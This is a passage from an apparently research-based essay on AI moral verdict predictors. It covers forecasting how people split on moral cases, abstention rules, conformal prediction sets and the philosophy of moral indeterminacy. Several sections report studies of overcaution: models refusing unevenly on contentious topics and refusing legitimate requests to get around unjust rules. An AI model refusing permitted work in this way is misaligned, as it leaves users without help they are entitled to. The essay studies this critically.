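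Base models may do better on divided questions partly because they spread their probability over every answer, whatever the question. A model that does this will do well wherever people are divided, even if it cannot tell which questions divide them. The researchers also read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. That difference probably favours the tuned models, which did better when they stated percentages, so it does not explain why they did worse than the base models on divided questions.

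One alternative is to tune a model on records of human choices. The Centaur models, for example, are versions of Llama trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. They kept more of the base model's spread on divided questions, but the one Hu and colleagues examined scored 8.5 overall, lower than the ordinary tuned version's 16.6. No method in their comparison combined the strengths of both.

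Describing a narrower group made the predictions less accurate. The average loss was about one point for gender but ten for religious practice. Groups differ unusually strongly on the questions used, so these losses are probably close to the worst case. Still, religion is likely to divide people on assisted death.

### Asking for the shares

If a tuned model tends to repeat one answer, asking it how people's answers divide may be better than sampling its replies. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 120 matched settings, using tasks that involved detecting hate speech, identifying emotions and judging which chatbot reply is more helpful. In the first method, the model stated what proportion of annotators would choose a label. In the second, it named the most likely label ten times, and the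 researchers counted the answers.

Stated proportions were closer than sampling to the human shares in 92.5% of the settings on randomly drawn items, and in 98.3% on items that divided people. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label. This makes sense, because a model sampled ten times can give its best guess every time. A developer who wants a verdict distribution should therefore ask the model for one. The sampling results from the Moral Dilemma Dataset may understate how well the same models could have forecast the split.

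Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning helps. Many recent models learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards correct ones. The researchers compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason this way, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

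On the divided items, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares in only 18% of 50 matched settings. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped, but asking the ordinary chat models to think step by step before answering helped in 70% of settings. So the cause seems to be the training with verifiable rewards rather than reasoning itself. But Hu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from step-by-step reasoning on their broader set of questions, where GPT-4.1's score fell by about a point and a half.

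A possible explanation comes from 40 cases that Ni and colleagues read closely. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's output described how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one correct answer could well encourage the reasoning model's approach. But the effect may differ for moral verdicts, because hate speech annotators have guidelines to follow and people judging Anna's promise do not.

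On the divided items, the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, so a constant forecast of 50% could never be off by more than 17 points. Averaged over model sizes, the language models were off by 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and the prompt.

This gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a predictor, though. Ni and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a small model, on thousands of human shares for the chatbot task. On the divided items it was off by only 9 points, less than any of the language models. But on random items its forecasts of disagreement had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.003), probably because it had learned to give middling forecasts for everything. On hate speech and the emotion tasks, small models trained on human shares did detect disagreement, often better than the large ones. A test of a moral verdict predictor should therefore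 include clear cases as well as split ones, and check whether the forecasts distinguish them.

### Matching verdicts with different grounds

Even a predictor that gets the verdicts right may link them to different considerations than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to give reasons as well as verdicts. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, and three annotators from a pool of five judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority label on 88–89% of items.

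The annotators' and models' grounds differed most on items about duties and excuses. In one, someone asks whether the driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. More generally, the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant", at 38%, whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

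Annotators and models also cited different principles for these judgments. For duties and excuses, annotators cited keeping promises most often, at 27% of mentions. The models cited it much less and referred more often to harm, respect and justice.

People also disagree with one another about grounds, which accounts for part of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the principles two annotators chose for the same duty item overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.24 for an annotator and a model. The models were therefore only slightly further from the annotators than the annotators were from each other. The consistent shift from some principles to others is stronger evidence of a difference, but it comes from five people with a broadly Central European background, so another group might show a different shift.

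*Whose Alignment?* (2026) found something similar in decisions by organisations. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's policy.

This matters for a moral verdict predictor when a case changes. Suppose two predictors both forecast 50% for Anna's half-promise, one because it has learned how people judge ambiguous promises and the other because it has learned how they judge hurt feelings. If Anna had been sober and her words clear, most people would presumably say that she must vote for Mary. The first predictor's forecast would rise sharply, but the second's would barely change, since Mary would be no more hurt than before.

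Machidon and colleagues stress that the reasons a model gives for its verdict may not be what produced it, so a developer cannot tell from them which kind of predictor the model is. The developer can learn more by changing one detail of a case at a time, polling people on each version, and checking whether the model's forecasts change with the votes.

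## Abstaining

A developer can let a moral verdict predictor withhold verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The usual method for deciding which verdicts to withhold is Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the most probable verdict has probability *p*, naming it costs 1 − *p* on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to abstain whenever

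1 − *p* > *c*.

Suppose the penalty for abstaining, *c*, is 0.3, and the penalty for an incorrect verdict is 1, where a verdict is incorrect if it differs from that of a randomly drawn person. If 55% of people condemn an act, answering "wrong" has an expected penalty of 0.45, so the predictor should abstain. If 90% condemn it, the expected penalty is only 0.10, so the predictor should answer. At 70%, answering and abstaining have the same expected penalty. With two possible verdicts, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected penalty for giving it is at most 0.5, and a predictor with *c* at 0.5 or more never abstains.

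The rule produces abstentions on split cases only if the developer scores the predictor against individual people's verdicts. If the developer scores it against the majority label instead, the majority verdict is always correct, so abstaining never improves the score of a predictor that has accurate figures for how many people hold each verdict.

Chow's rule is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and declines others. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the fraction of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the model's average loss on those cases. As an example of how the two change together, suppose a predictor estimates the majority's share exactly in each of 100 cases, and that share is 95% in 40 cases, 80% in 30 and 55% in 30.

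| Cost of abstaining | Cases answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 100% | 21.5% |
| 0.3 | Majorities of 95% and 80% | 70% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | Majorities of 95% only | 40% | 5% |

As the penalty for abstaining falls, the predictor makes fewer mistakes per answer but gives fewer answers. At *c* = 0.3, the policy in the middle row has a total expected penalty of 17 (8 for mistakes and 9 for abstentions), compared with 21.5 for answering everything and 20 for answering only the clearest cases. The predictor reaches the 5% error rate in the bottom row by leaving out the cases that divide people, much as ETHICS does to make high scores possible. An error rate reported without coverage is therefore close to meaningless.

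Few developers can say how heavily to penalize an abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to a fixed penalty. A developer can cap the selective risk and have the predictor answer as many cases as the cap allows, or set a minimum coverage and have the predictor make as few mistakes as possible while meeting it.

The predictor doesn't need exact shares to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when *c* is 0.2, it is enough to know that a probability exceeds 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. But errors near the threshold matter, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. If abstaining carries a loss of 0.3, a predictor that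 reports 80% when the true share is 60% will answer, with an expected loss of 0.4, when it should have abstained.

Language models are prone to this mistake if a developer treats how often a model repeats a verdict as that verdict's probability. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum used for *SCRUPLES*. GPT-4.1 returned the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of the dilemmas. With *c* at 0.3, a developer who used those frequencies as probabilities would have the model abstain on only the other 3.9%, however divided the forum's members were.

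### A divided public or an ignorant model

Chow's rule uses only the probability of the top verdict. If that is 50%, the predictor abstains whether people are evenly divided or the predictor has no information about what they think.

The Dirichlet output described earlier can separate these. Let *m* be the expected share of people who say "wrong" and *A* the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The variance of one randomly drawn vote then has two parts:

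*m*(1 − *m*) = *m*(1 − *m*) × *A*/(*A* + 1) + *m*(1 − *m*) × 1/(*A* + 1).

The first part is the division the model expects among people. The second is model uncertainty, the variance of the share itself.

| Output | Total | Division among people | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(50, 50) | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.002 |
| Dirichlet(1, 1) | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Dirichlet(0.1, 0.1) | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.208 |

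A developer can set a separate limit for each purpose. If model uncertainty is high, the predictor should withhold its forecast. The remedy is to poll people, since even a small poll can then change the forecast a lot.

If model uncertainty is low, the predictor has no reason to withhold its forecast, even when it forecasts an even split. It is useful to know that people are about equally divided, just as it is to know that an election will be close. Whether to give a verdict on what is right is a separate decision. As the calculation of odds showed, an even vote is no evidence for either side, so a predictor that has only votes to go on may well have reason to withhold a verdict.

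All this relies on an accurate *A*, which requires several votes per training case and a test of its own.

### Prediction sets

A predictor can return a set of verdicts instead of choosing between one verdict and none. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the label at a rate the developer fixes in advance, such as 90%. It needs *n* calibration cases, which have labels but were not used in training. The simplest version works as follows, where α is the rate of misses the developer will accept.

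1. For each calibration case, record the probability the model gave to the label.
2. Sort these numbers and find the one in position α(*n* + 1), rounded down, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold.
3. For a new case, return every verdict whose probability is at least as high as the threshold.

The set then contains the label with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger.

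But the guarantee applies to whatever labels the developer used for calibration. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) show that calibrating on majority labels produces sets that cover the majority label but miss too many of the other answers experts give. They instead calibrate on each case's distribution of labels. In the simplest version, they draw one label per case at random, giving each label a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it, and then calibrate as usual.

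Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and α is 0.1, so the threshold is the tenth smallest recorded number. People split 90–10 on 59 of the cases and 60–40 on the other 40, and the model predicts these shares exactly. With majority labels, every recorded number is 0.9 or 0.6, and the threshold is 0.6. With randomly drawn votes, the minority label goes to about six of the 59 cases, whose recorded number becomes 0.1, and about 16 of the 40, whose number becomes 0.4. The threshold then drops to 0.4.

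| Share who say "wrong" in the new case | Set after calibrating on majority labels | Set after calibrating on votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 60% | Wrong | Wrong, not wrong |
| 50% | Empty | Wrong, not wrong |

On a mix of cases like the calibration set, the first method covers a randomly drawn person's verdict 78% of the time, well short of the 90% target. The second covers it 94% of the time.

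The set "wrong, not wrong" lists the verdicts to expect from people, so it does not imply that both are correct. The two verdicts contradict each other, and the calibration provides no evidence about which is true. The set is not a response set either, because it can come from a population in which every person accepts only one answer. When only two verdicts are possible, the full set rules out neither, so it gives a user as little information as an abstention does. It also has the weakness of Chow's rule, since a model that gives 50% for lack of information returns the same set.

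Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers. Stutz and colleagues tested their method on photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses and dermatologists who often disagreed. They aimed to cover 73% of the weight that the dermatologists' rankings gave to different diagnoses. Calibrating on majority labels covered only 62%. Their method reached the target, but the average set grew from 2.66 diagnoses to 4.57. (They drew ten labels per case, which makes the results steadier. The proven guarantee then weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to 1 − α.)

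The target also holds only on average over cases. In the example above, the sets cover every vote on the 60–40 cases and 90% of votes on the others, but a different mix could cover the split cases less well than the others.

For a moral verdict predictor, it may be better if the guarantee covers the share of people who give each verdict. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) uses regions that contain a case's whole label distribution with a probability of at least 1 − α. With two verdicts, such a region is a range for one number, such as "between 45% and 60% of people would call this wrong". Stutz and colleagues consider this kind of output hard to interpret, which is surely true with 419 diagnoses but less so with two verdicts. A range also distinguishes an even split from ignorance, because a model with no information would have to return a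 very wide one.

### Reasons for abstaining

A predictor that abstains is more helpful if it explains why, because "No verdict on this case" alone leaves the user with nothing to do next. At least three reasons for abstaining are worth distinguishing.

| Reason | Sample output | Helps if |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | "Did Anna promise Mary her vote, or only say she was leaning that way?" | Someone can supply the fact |
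| A person should judge | "Please take this to the party's ethics committee." | That person has knowledge or authority the predictor lacks |
| The predictor takes no side | "People are evenly divided, and this system gives no verdict of its own." | The forecast is sound but doesn't support a verdict |

In the case of the forgotten promise, asking whether Anna promised is a sensible first step, but nobody can answer. The predictor can still report what people agree she should do if she promised, and what they agree she should do if she did not.

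For the half-promise, a request for more facts would be misleading, because Anna and Mary already know all of them. The ethics committee could settle the matter by ruling on what counts as a promise, but its contribution would be authority rather than knowledge. (A predictor could also say that no fact settles the question, which is a claim about morality and more than an abstention.)

In the assisted death case, the facts are known and people hold firm convictions. The predictor can report the even split and take no side. If the daughter faces prosecution, it should also refer her to a lawyer.

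Research on passing cases to people is known as learning to defer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists work on choosing among several experts and on training models to complement the experts' strengths. In most of this work, there is a correct answer that the expert may be better at finding than the model. When people disagree about a moral case, the choice of expert can determine the verdict, as the choice of jurors can in jury learning.

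Consulting a randomly chosen person doesn't help either, because that person's verdict predicts other people's verdicts less accurately than the majority verdict does.

Referring the cases where the model and a person are most likely to disagree to that person can also be a mistake. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes such a rule, which can select questions on which the two disagree wildly although neither answer helps to predict the outcome. The choice of cases should depend on how much the person's answer would improve the decision.

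Some existing tests don't separate these reasons. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models that answer from supplied documents refuse when they should, has a category for questions that are not factual. Its examples include whether lying is always wrong and whether a $35,000 car is expensive when the document gives no benchmark for "expensive". Adding a benchmark to the document would settle the question about the car, but no added sentence would settle the one about lying in the same way.

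### How often language models abstain

General language models rarely withhold a verdict when the prompt asks for one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared several prompts on 1,200 versions of their Reddit dilemmas, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models could choose the forum's option of asking for more information. They gave no verdict 0.2% of the time when the prompt requested an explanation followed by a verdict, 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt, and 21.0% when the researchers sent only the dilemma.

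Removing the instructions also reduced the share of replies that blamed the narrator, from 38.2% under the main prompt to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. These figures are approximate because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 replies agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time, but agreed on whether the narrator was to blame 88.7% of the time.

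Models also tend to stay neutral only if the prompt offers neutrality as an option. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions that divide people, including 100 anecdotes from *SCRUPLES*. GPT-4o usually picked a side when the prompt did not mention a neutral answer, so the researchers offered one throughout. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly. They took sides much more often when they compared two written arguments for opposite answers, even though they could declare a tie. A developer who tests only direct answers could therefore overestimate how neutral a model will be when it judges other models' replies.

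The wording of the option matters too, but the evidence is mixed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) let models and people flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients. People often did, but the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with four other options, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", changed the rate of indecision for some models, but it remained rare.

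In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two abstract values mattered more and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. "Depends" is an easy answer when the question is whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since it usually does depend. Choosing a coin flip in a kidney allocation case is different because the flip decides who gets the kidney. When the researchers offered the same two options in concrete dilemmas about AI risk, some Mistral models were neutral nearly every time, while Llama models mostly picked a side.

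More recent models seem to refuse very rarely. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports abstentions on two kinds of question used to test for bias: yes-or-no questions and dilemmas with a choice between two actions.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Choice between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.2% | 12.4% |
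| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 17.0% |

The two older models at the bottom react to the format in opposite ways, so a single refusal rate for either would be misleading.

A reply can discuss both views without reaching a verdict, so low refusal rates do not show that models take sides in ordinary conversation. Refusing and hedging appear to be separate behaviours. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined refusals from 16 models and found no hedging in any of them. Models also differ in how they refuse. On sensitive topics, including moral and political questions, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than other models, while Claude models usually gave some explanation.

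Training a model to abstain more often is easier than training it to abstain on the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 3,960 kidney allocation decisions by 132 people, who could flip a coin instead of choosing. None of the models expressed indecision before training, and all of them did so fairly often afterwards. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Comparing only the overall rates of indecision would not have revealed these errors.

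### Objections

People seek advice mostly about hard cases, which are the ones where Chow's rule makes a predictor abstain. A designer could raise *c*, the penalty for abstaining, when a user badly needs an answer, since the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* vary from case to case. When human judgment is evenly split, however, a higher *c* only makes the predictor name a verdict it has no basis for.

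A better reply is that a predictor can withhold its verdict and still tell the daughter in the assisted death case how people divide and what each side's reasons are. This reply is an objection to a bare refusal, which *Think Again!* (2025) treats as acceptable when it calls neutrality or refusal the ideal response to controversial questions in most applications. Radharapu and colleagues are more cautious and accept that disagreement alone is not enough reason for a neutral answer.

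Models can also abstain unevenly. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions about contentious US issues. Claude Opus 4 refused 37.8% of the time on legal abortion, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 83.3% on gun control. Adding arguments to the prompt greatly reduced the refusals, even when the arguments were balanced. Those arguments don't change how divided people are on an issue, so the refusals must depend on something other than division.

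*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports similar behavior in Llama 3.1-405B, which refused mainly on sensitive topics. The model declined to judge "It's okay to have an abortion", but also "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations", which few people are likely to dispute.

A rule based on measured shares would avoid this kind of unevenness, and a developer could publish the coverage for each topic so that others can check. Coverage would still be unequal, because a predictor should withhold its forecasts more often for groups it predicts less accurately, such as the groups defined by religious practice in SimBench.

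The hardest objection to answer is that abstaining can favour one side. Suppose the daughter asks for advice before she acts. If she gets no verdict and does nothing, her father receives no help, which is the outcome opponents of assisted death want. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In most cases, the models engaged with what was wrong with the rule and still declined. These cases show how a refusal can leave a rule in force whatever its merits, although they are not cases where human judgment is split.

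Friendly evasion can favour the narrator. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the prompt, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 changed the other way. Much of this came from the prompt without instructions, where the models were also most likely to give no verdict.

An abstention differs from a verdict even when the same action follows, because nobody has told the daughter that helping would be wrong and she can still ask someone else. The predictor could also point out what will happen if she does nothing. But the effect on her father remains, and a developer should include it in the penalty for abstaining. If everyone who receives no verdict refrains from acting, an abstention has the same practical result as the verdict "wrong". On an even split, the penalty for abstaining by the same measure is then 0.5 rather than 0.3, which is no lower than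 the penalty for answering.

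## Disagreement and the absence of a fact

Abstaining on a split case leaves open whether the moral question has an answer. The split itself also seems to leave this open, since people could agree or disagree whether or not a fact settles the question. If 1,000 people who know the facts divide 500 to 500, one side may be right, or there may be nothing for either side to be right about.

| | A fact settles the question | No fact settles the question |
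|---|---|---|
| People agree | Torturing a puppy for fun: everyone says it is wrong, and it is | The half-promise, put to 1,000 people who all find both answers reasonable and all pick "wrong" to be on the safe side |
| People are divided | The forgotten promise: Anna either promised or did not, and everyone agrees on what follows in each case | The half-promise in the original poll, with all the facts known and a vote of 500 to 500 |

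People can disagree about a moral question that has a determinate answer, as they do about the forgotten promise, at least if the question is what Anna ought to do given what really happened at the party. They can also agree when the answer is indeterminate, as the unanimous vote on the half-promise shows.

The right-hand column assumes that moral questions can lack an answer. Philosophers who deny this would leave that column empty, and they have even more reason to deny that a split vote proves a question has no answer. The assisted death case belongs in the bottom row, but its column is in dispute.

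Disagreement could still be evidence of indeterminacy. A cough is neither necessary nor sufficient for pneumonia, but it is a reason to suspect it.

### The argument from disagreement

In 1977 the philosopher John Mackie used disagreement as evidence that there are no moral facts at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses this "argument from relativity".

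1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
2. This could be because people perceive objective values, most of them very badly. Or it could be because people come to approve of the way of life they already take part in, as when people favour monogamy because they live monogamously.
3. The second explanation is better.
4. So there are probably no objective values.

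Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he put their disagreements down to inadequate evidence.

The step from 3 to 4 is the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the way-of-life explanation is neutral on whether moral facts exist. People could favour monogamy because they live monogamously, whether or not monogamy is good. So the explanation at most removes a reason to believe in moral facts. Losing that reason would be serious if the explanation also covered cases where people have come to agree, such as the wrongness of slavery, because believers in moral facts often cite these cases.

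A direct argument needs a premise that connects facts with agreement. David Wiggins proposed one in 1987: if something is true, it will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". For assisted death, the argument would then be:

1. If there were a fact about whether the daughter did wrong, people in ideal circumstances would come to agree on it.
2. People would not come to agree on it, even in ideal circumstances.
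3. So there is no such fact.

This argument is valid, but a poll gives little support to its second premise, because people who answer polls are not in ideal circumstances. There is a fact about Anna's forgotten promise, but clear thinking alone would not now lead people to agree on it, so the first premise holds only if the ideal circumstances include a recording of the party.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, can explain in several ways why people disagree about a question that has an answer. People may disagree about non-moral facts. For example, supporters and opponents of the death penalty often disagree about whether it deters crime. Nobody disputes what the daughter did, but people may disagree about whether accepting such acts would put pressure on other patients. Bias is another cause, since people resist moral views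 that imply their own behaviour is immoral. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

Realists can also point to disagreements on other subjects. If one person believes that the Earth is more than four thousand years old and another denies it, nobody concludes that the Earth has no age.

How much moral disagreement would remain without ignorance and bias is an empirical question that nobody can yet answer well. One possible example of such disagreement comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. John Doris and colleagues argue that ignorance of non-moral facts does not plausibly explain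 the difference, but they acknowledge that their conclusion is tentative. The people studied may not have thought systematically about their views. Philosophers have done so and still disagree, but they also disagree about which method of reflection is right.

Even if the argument showed that there is no fact about assisted death, there could still be facts about other moral questions. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, describes realism as the claim that there are some objective moral truths, not that every moral question has one. A realist could therefore accept that there is no fact about the daughter's case and still hold that there is one about the puppy's.

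Disagreement may be stronger evidence against moral knowledge than against moral facts. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that your belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. On this principle, many of the people polled about assisted death do not know that their answer is right, though one of the two answers could still be true.

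### "No right answer" and "I am uncertain"

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who don't know the answer to a question too readily conclude that it has none. Someone who has heard the arguments about assisted death and finds neither side convincing is entitled to say "I am uncertain". "There is no right answer" is a claim about morality, just as "she did wrong" is, and it needs a separate argument. Failing to find an answer is not such an argument. A person who can't tell whether a jar holds an odd or even number of coins has no reason to think the number is neither.

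Constantinescu notes in *Moral Vagueness* that Dworkin, who had long argued that every legal question has a determinate answer, extended this view to ethics in 2011. One can accept that a claim of indeterminacy needs an argument and still doubt that all such arguments fail.

Gamester's *Expressivism and moral vagueness* (2025) makes a similar distinction with an example. Batman knows that it is wrong for the Joker to press a button if and only if the button is connected to explosives, but he cannot find out whether it is. What Batman knows justifies neither verdict, but the facts justify one of them. A question is indeterminate only if the facts justify neither verdict.

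An accurate forecast that people will split evenly on a moral question can't justify a moral verdict predictor in flagging the question as indeterminate. The flag needs a separate argument that the question has no determinate answer.

In a 1994 paper that Constantinescu quotes, Russ Shafer-Landau suggests that believers in objective morality should drop the assumption that "morality is entirely determinate". Some questions may have no uniquely correct answer, which would explain why even ideal judges fail to agree on them. This weakens the argument from disagreement considerably, because realists can then explain the disagreements that remain once ignorance and bias are removed. Shafer-Landau does not treat disagreement as proof of indeterminacy, so the realist still has to show that the question is indeterminate.

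One objection is that ideal judges would notice the indeterminacy and agree about it. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, gives the example of Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. People who disagree about whether Cornelius is a kitten will soon agree that he is a borderline case. The moral questions people fight over most fiercely don't seem to be the ones that most plausibly involve vagueness.

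Realists have replied that failing to agree is not the same as disagreeing. If two people both think that Cornelius is a borderline case of a kitten, they fail to agree that he is one, but neither says that the other is wrong. Parfit had another explanation, which allows for real disputes. He suggested that people may wrongly assume that an act must be either wrong or not wrong, and might stop arguing if they gave up that assumption.

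A poll that lets people tick both answers can separate the two. If people merely fail to agree about the half-promise, many of them will tick both. People have firm convictions about assisted death and would presumably tick only one. Shafer-Landau's reply therefore fits the half-promise better than assisted death. Parfit's could apply to either, but applying it to assisted death would require showing that the assumption is wrong there.

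### Vague words in moral rules

Williams describes several ways in which moral indeterminacy can arise, each of which could provide the argument that Dworkin asks for.

One source of moral indeterminacy is the vagueness of the terms in moral rules. If morality forbids breaking promises, and a half-promise is a borderline case of a promise, it can be indeterminate whether going back on one breaks the rule. A rule against killing innocent people has the same problem, because "killing", "innocent" and "person" are all vague.

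A moral code written in perfectly precise words would still face vague cases, because people can make promises using almost any vague word. For example, someone who promises their family not to work at the weekend may wonder whether reading one email on a Saturday counts as work, and so whether it breaks the promise.

But even if it is indeterminate whether Anna promised, it may not be indeterminate what she ought to do. The rule about promises might have an exception for borderline cases. Anna would then be free to vote for Fred, and it would be a mistake to flag the moral question as indeterminate. The half-promise belongs in the right-hand column of the table only if morality has no such exception.

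The exact form of the rule can matter too. Some philosophers hold that borderline statements are neither true nor false, and others that they are both. Suppose the rule is "never make it true that you have broken a promise". If borderline statements are neither, Anna may vote for Fred, because doing so does not make it true that she has broken a promise. If they are both, she may not, because voting for him makes it true as well as false. On either view, the rule gives a definite answer about a borderline promise.

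### No settled exchange rate

Indeterminacy can also arise when values conflict. In an example Williams discusses, you can give a bag of goods either to a charity for homeless people or to an arts charity. You may know exactly how much good each donation would do and still not know which is better, because you also need an exchange rate between relieving suffering and supporting the arts. Williams follows the philosopher John Broome, who holds that no fact determines this rate.

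We can make this precise with invented numbers. The homeless charity would produce 6 units of relief and the arts charity 10 units of artistic value. If one unit of relief is worth *r* units of artistic value, the homeless charity is better when

6*r* > 10,

which means when *r* is more than about 1.67. If every rate from 1 to 3 is equally acceptable and none is the true one, no fact settles which donation is better.

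Adding a penny to the arts donation raises its value to 10.01. The homeless charity is now better when *r* is more than 1.668, which still falls between 1 and 3, so neither option is better at every acceptable rate. The arts donation is better at every acceptable rate only when its value exceeds 18 units.

If people torn between the charities were in a state of ordinary uncertainty about the true rate, we might represent that uncertainty by exact probabilities. Then, if the two options had exactly the same expected value, adding a penny to one of them would decide the choice. People who are torn don't find that it does. Williams attributes this observation to Chang and treats it as a possible reason to deny that hard choices between values are cases of ordinary uncertainty.

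Ruth Chang, by contrast, thinks these cases are determinate. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity is a fourth possible result of a comparison, alongside better, worse and equal. On this view, the homeless charity is definitely not better, whereas Broome thinks it is indeterminate whether it is.

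A poll is unlikely to decide between Broome and Chang. On either view, we would expect people to split over which charity is better, and a penny to make hardly any difference to the split. But an indeterminacy flag would be correct on Broome's view and not on Chang's.

Conflicts of this kind can affect Anna even if she made a clear promise while sober. Williams imagines someone who thinks that promises matter but that very good consequences can outweigh them. For that person, Anna must vote for Mary if Fred's policies are only slightly better, but for Fred if they are enormously better. There will probably be borderline cases in between.

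### Tiny steps from permissible to impermissible

A sorites series is a sequence of cases in which each differs only slightly from the next, but the first and last clearly deserve different verdicts. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) describes a father, Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. Write P(*n*) for "Darryl may look away for *n* seconds". The following argument seems to go wrong, but it is hard to say where.

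1. P(1).
2. For every *n*, if P(*n*), then P(*n* + 1).
3. Therefore P(300).

The conclusion is false and the first premise is true, so it seems the second must be false. But in classical logic this means that for some number *n*, Darryl may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1. It is hard to believe that a single second could matter so much, so many philosophers prefer to say that some lengths of time are borderline cases.

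Such series are easy to construct. Constantinescu borrows an example from Roy Sorensen in which taking 1 millilitre of blood for a test is fine and taking 5,000 is not. Wen observes that many people would accept killing one person to save a billion but not to save five, and that the cases in between seem vague. Some moral words may have sharp boundaries, though. A strict Kantian might say that a person stops being honest with their first lie.

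Williams thinks these series are a good reply to anyone who says that what we ought to do is never indeterminate. But they are less informative than the charity example, because they don't show which part of morality is responsible for the indeterminacy.

If we polled people about how long Darryl may look away, the share who say it's fine would presumably fall gradually from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the time got longer. Suppose it passes 50% at 40 seconds. A predictor that outputs only the majority verdict would switch from "it's fine" to "it's wrong" at that point, as if morality had a sharp boundary there. Where the switch happens also depends on who was polled, and it might come at 20 seconds if we asked only anxious parents. A predictor that outputs the distribution of verdicts avoids the sudden switch, but the point where its distribution crosses 50% isn't a moral boundary either.

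### Three accounts of indeterminacy

Philosophers disagree about what makes a case borderline. Dougherty distinguishes three standard accounts, which we can apply to a father who looks away for 40 seconds.

| Account | What is going on at 40 seconds |
|---|---|
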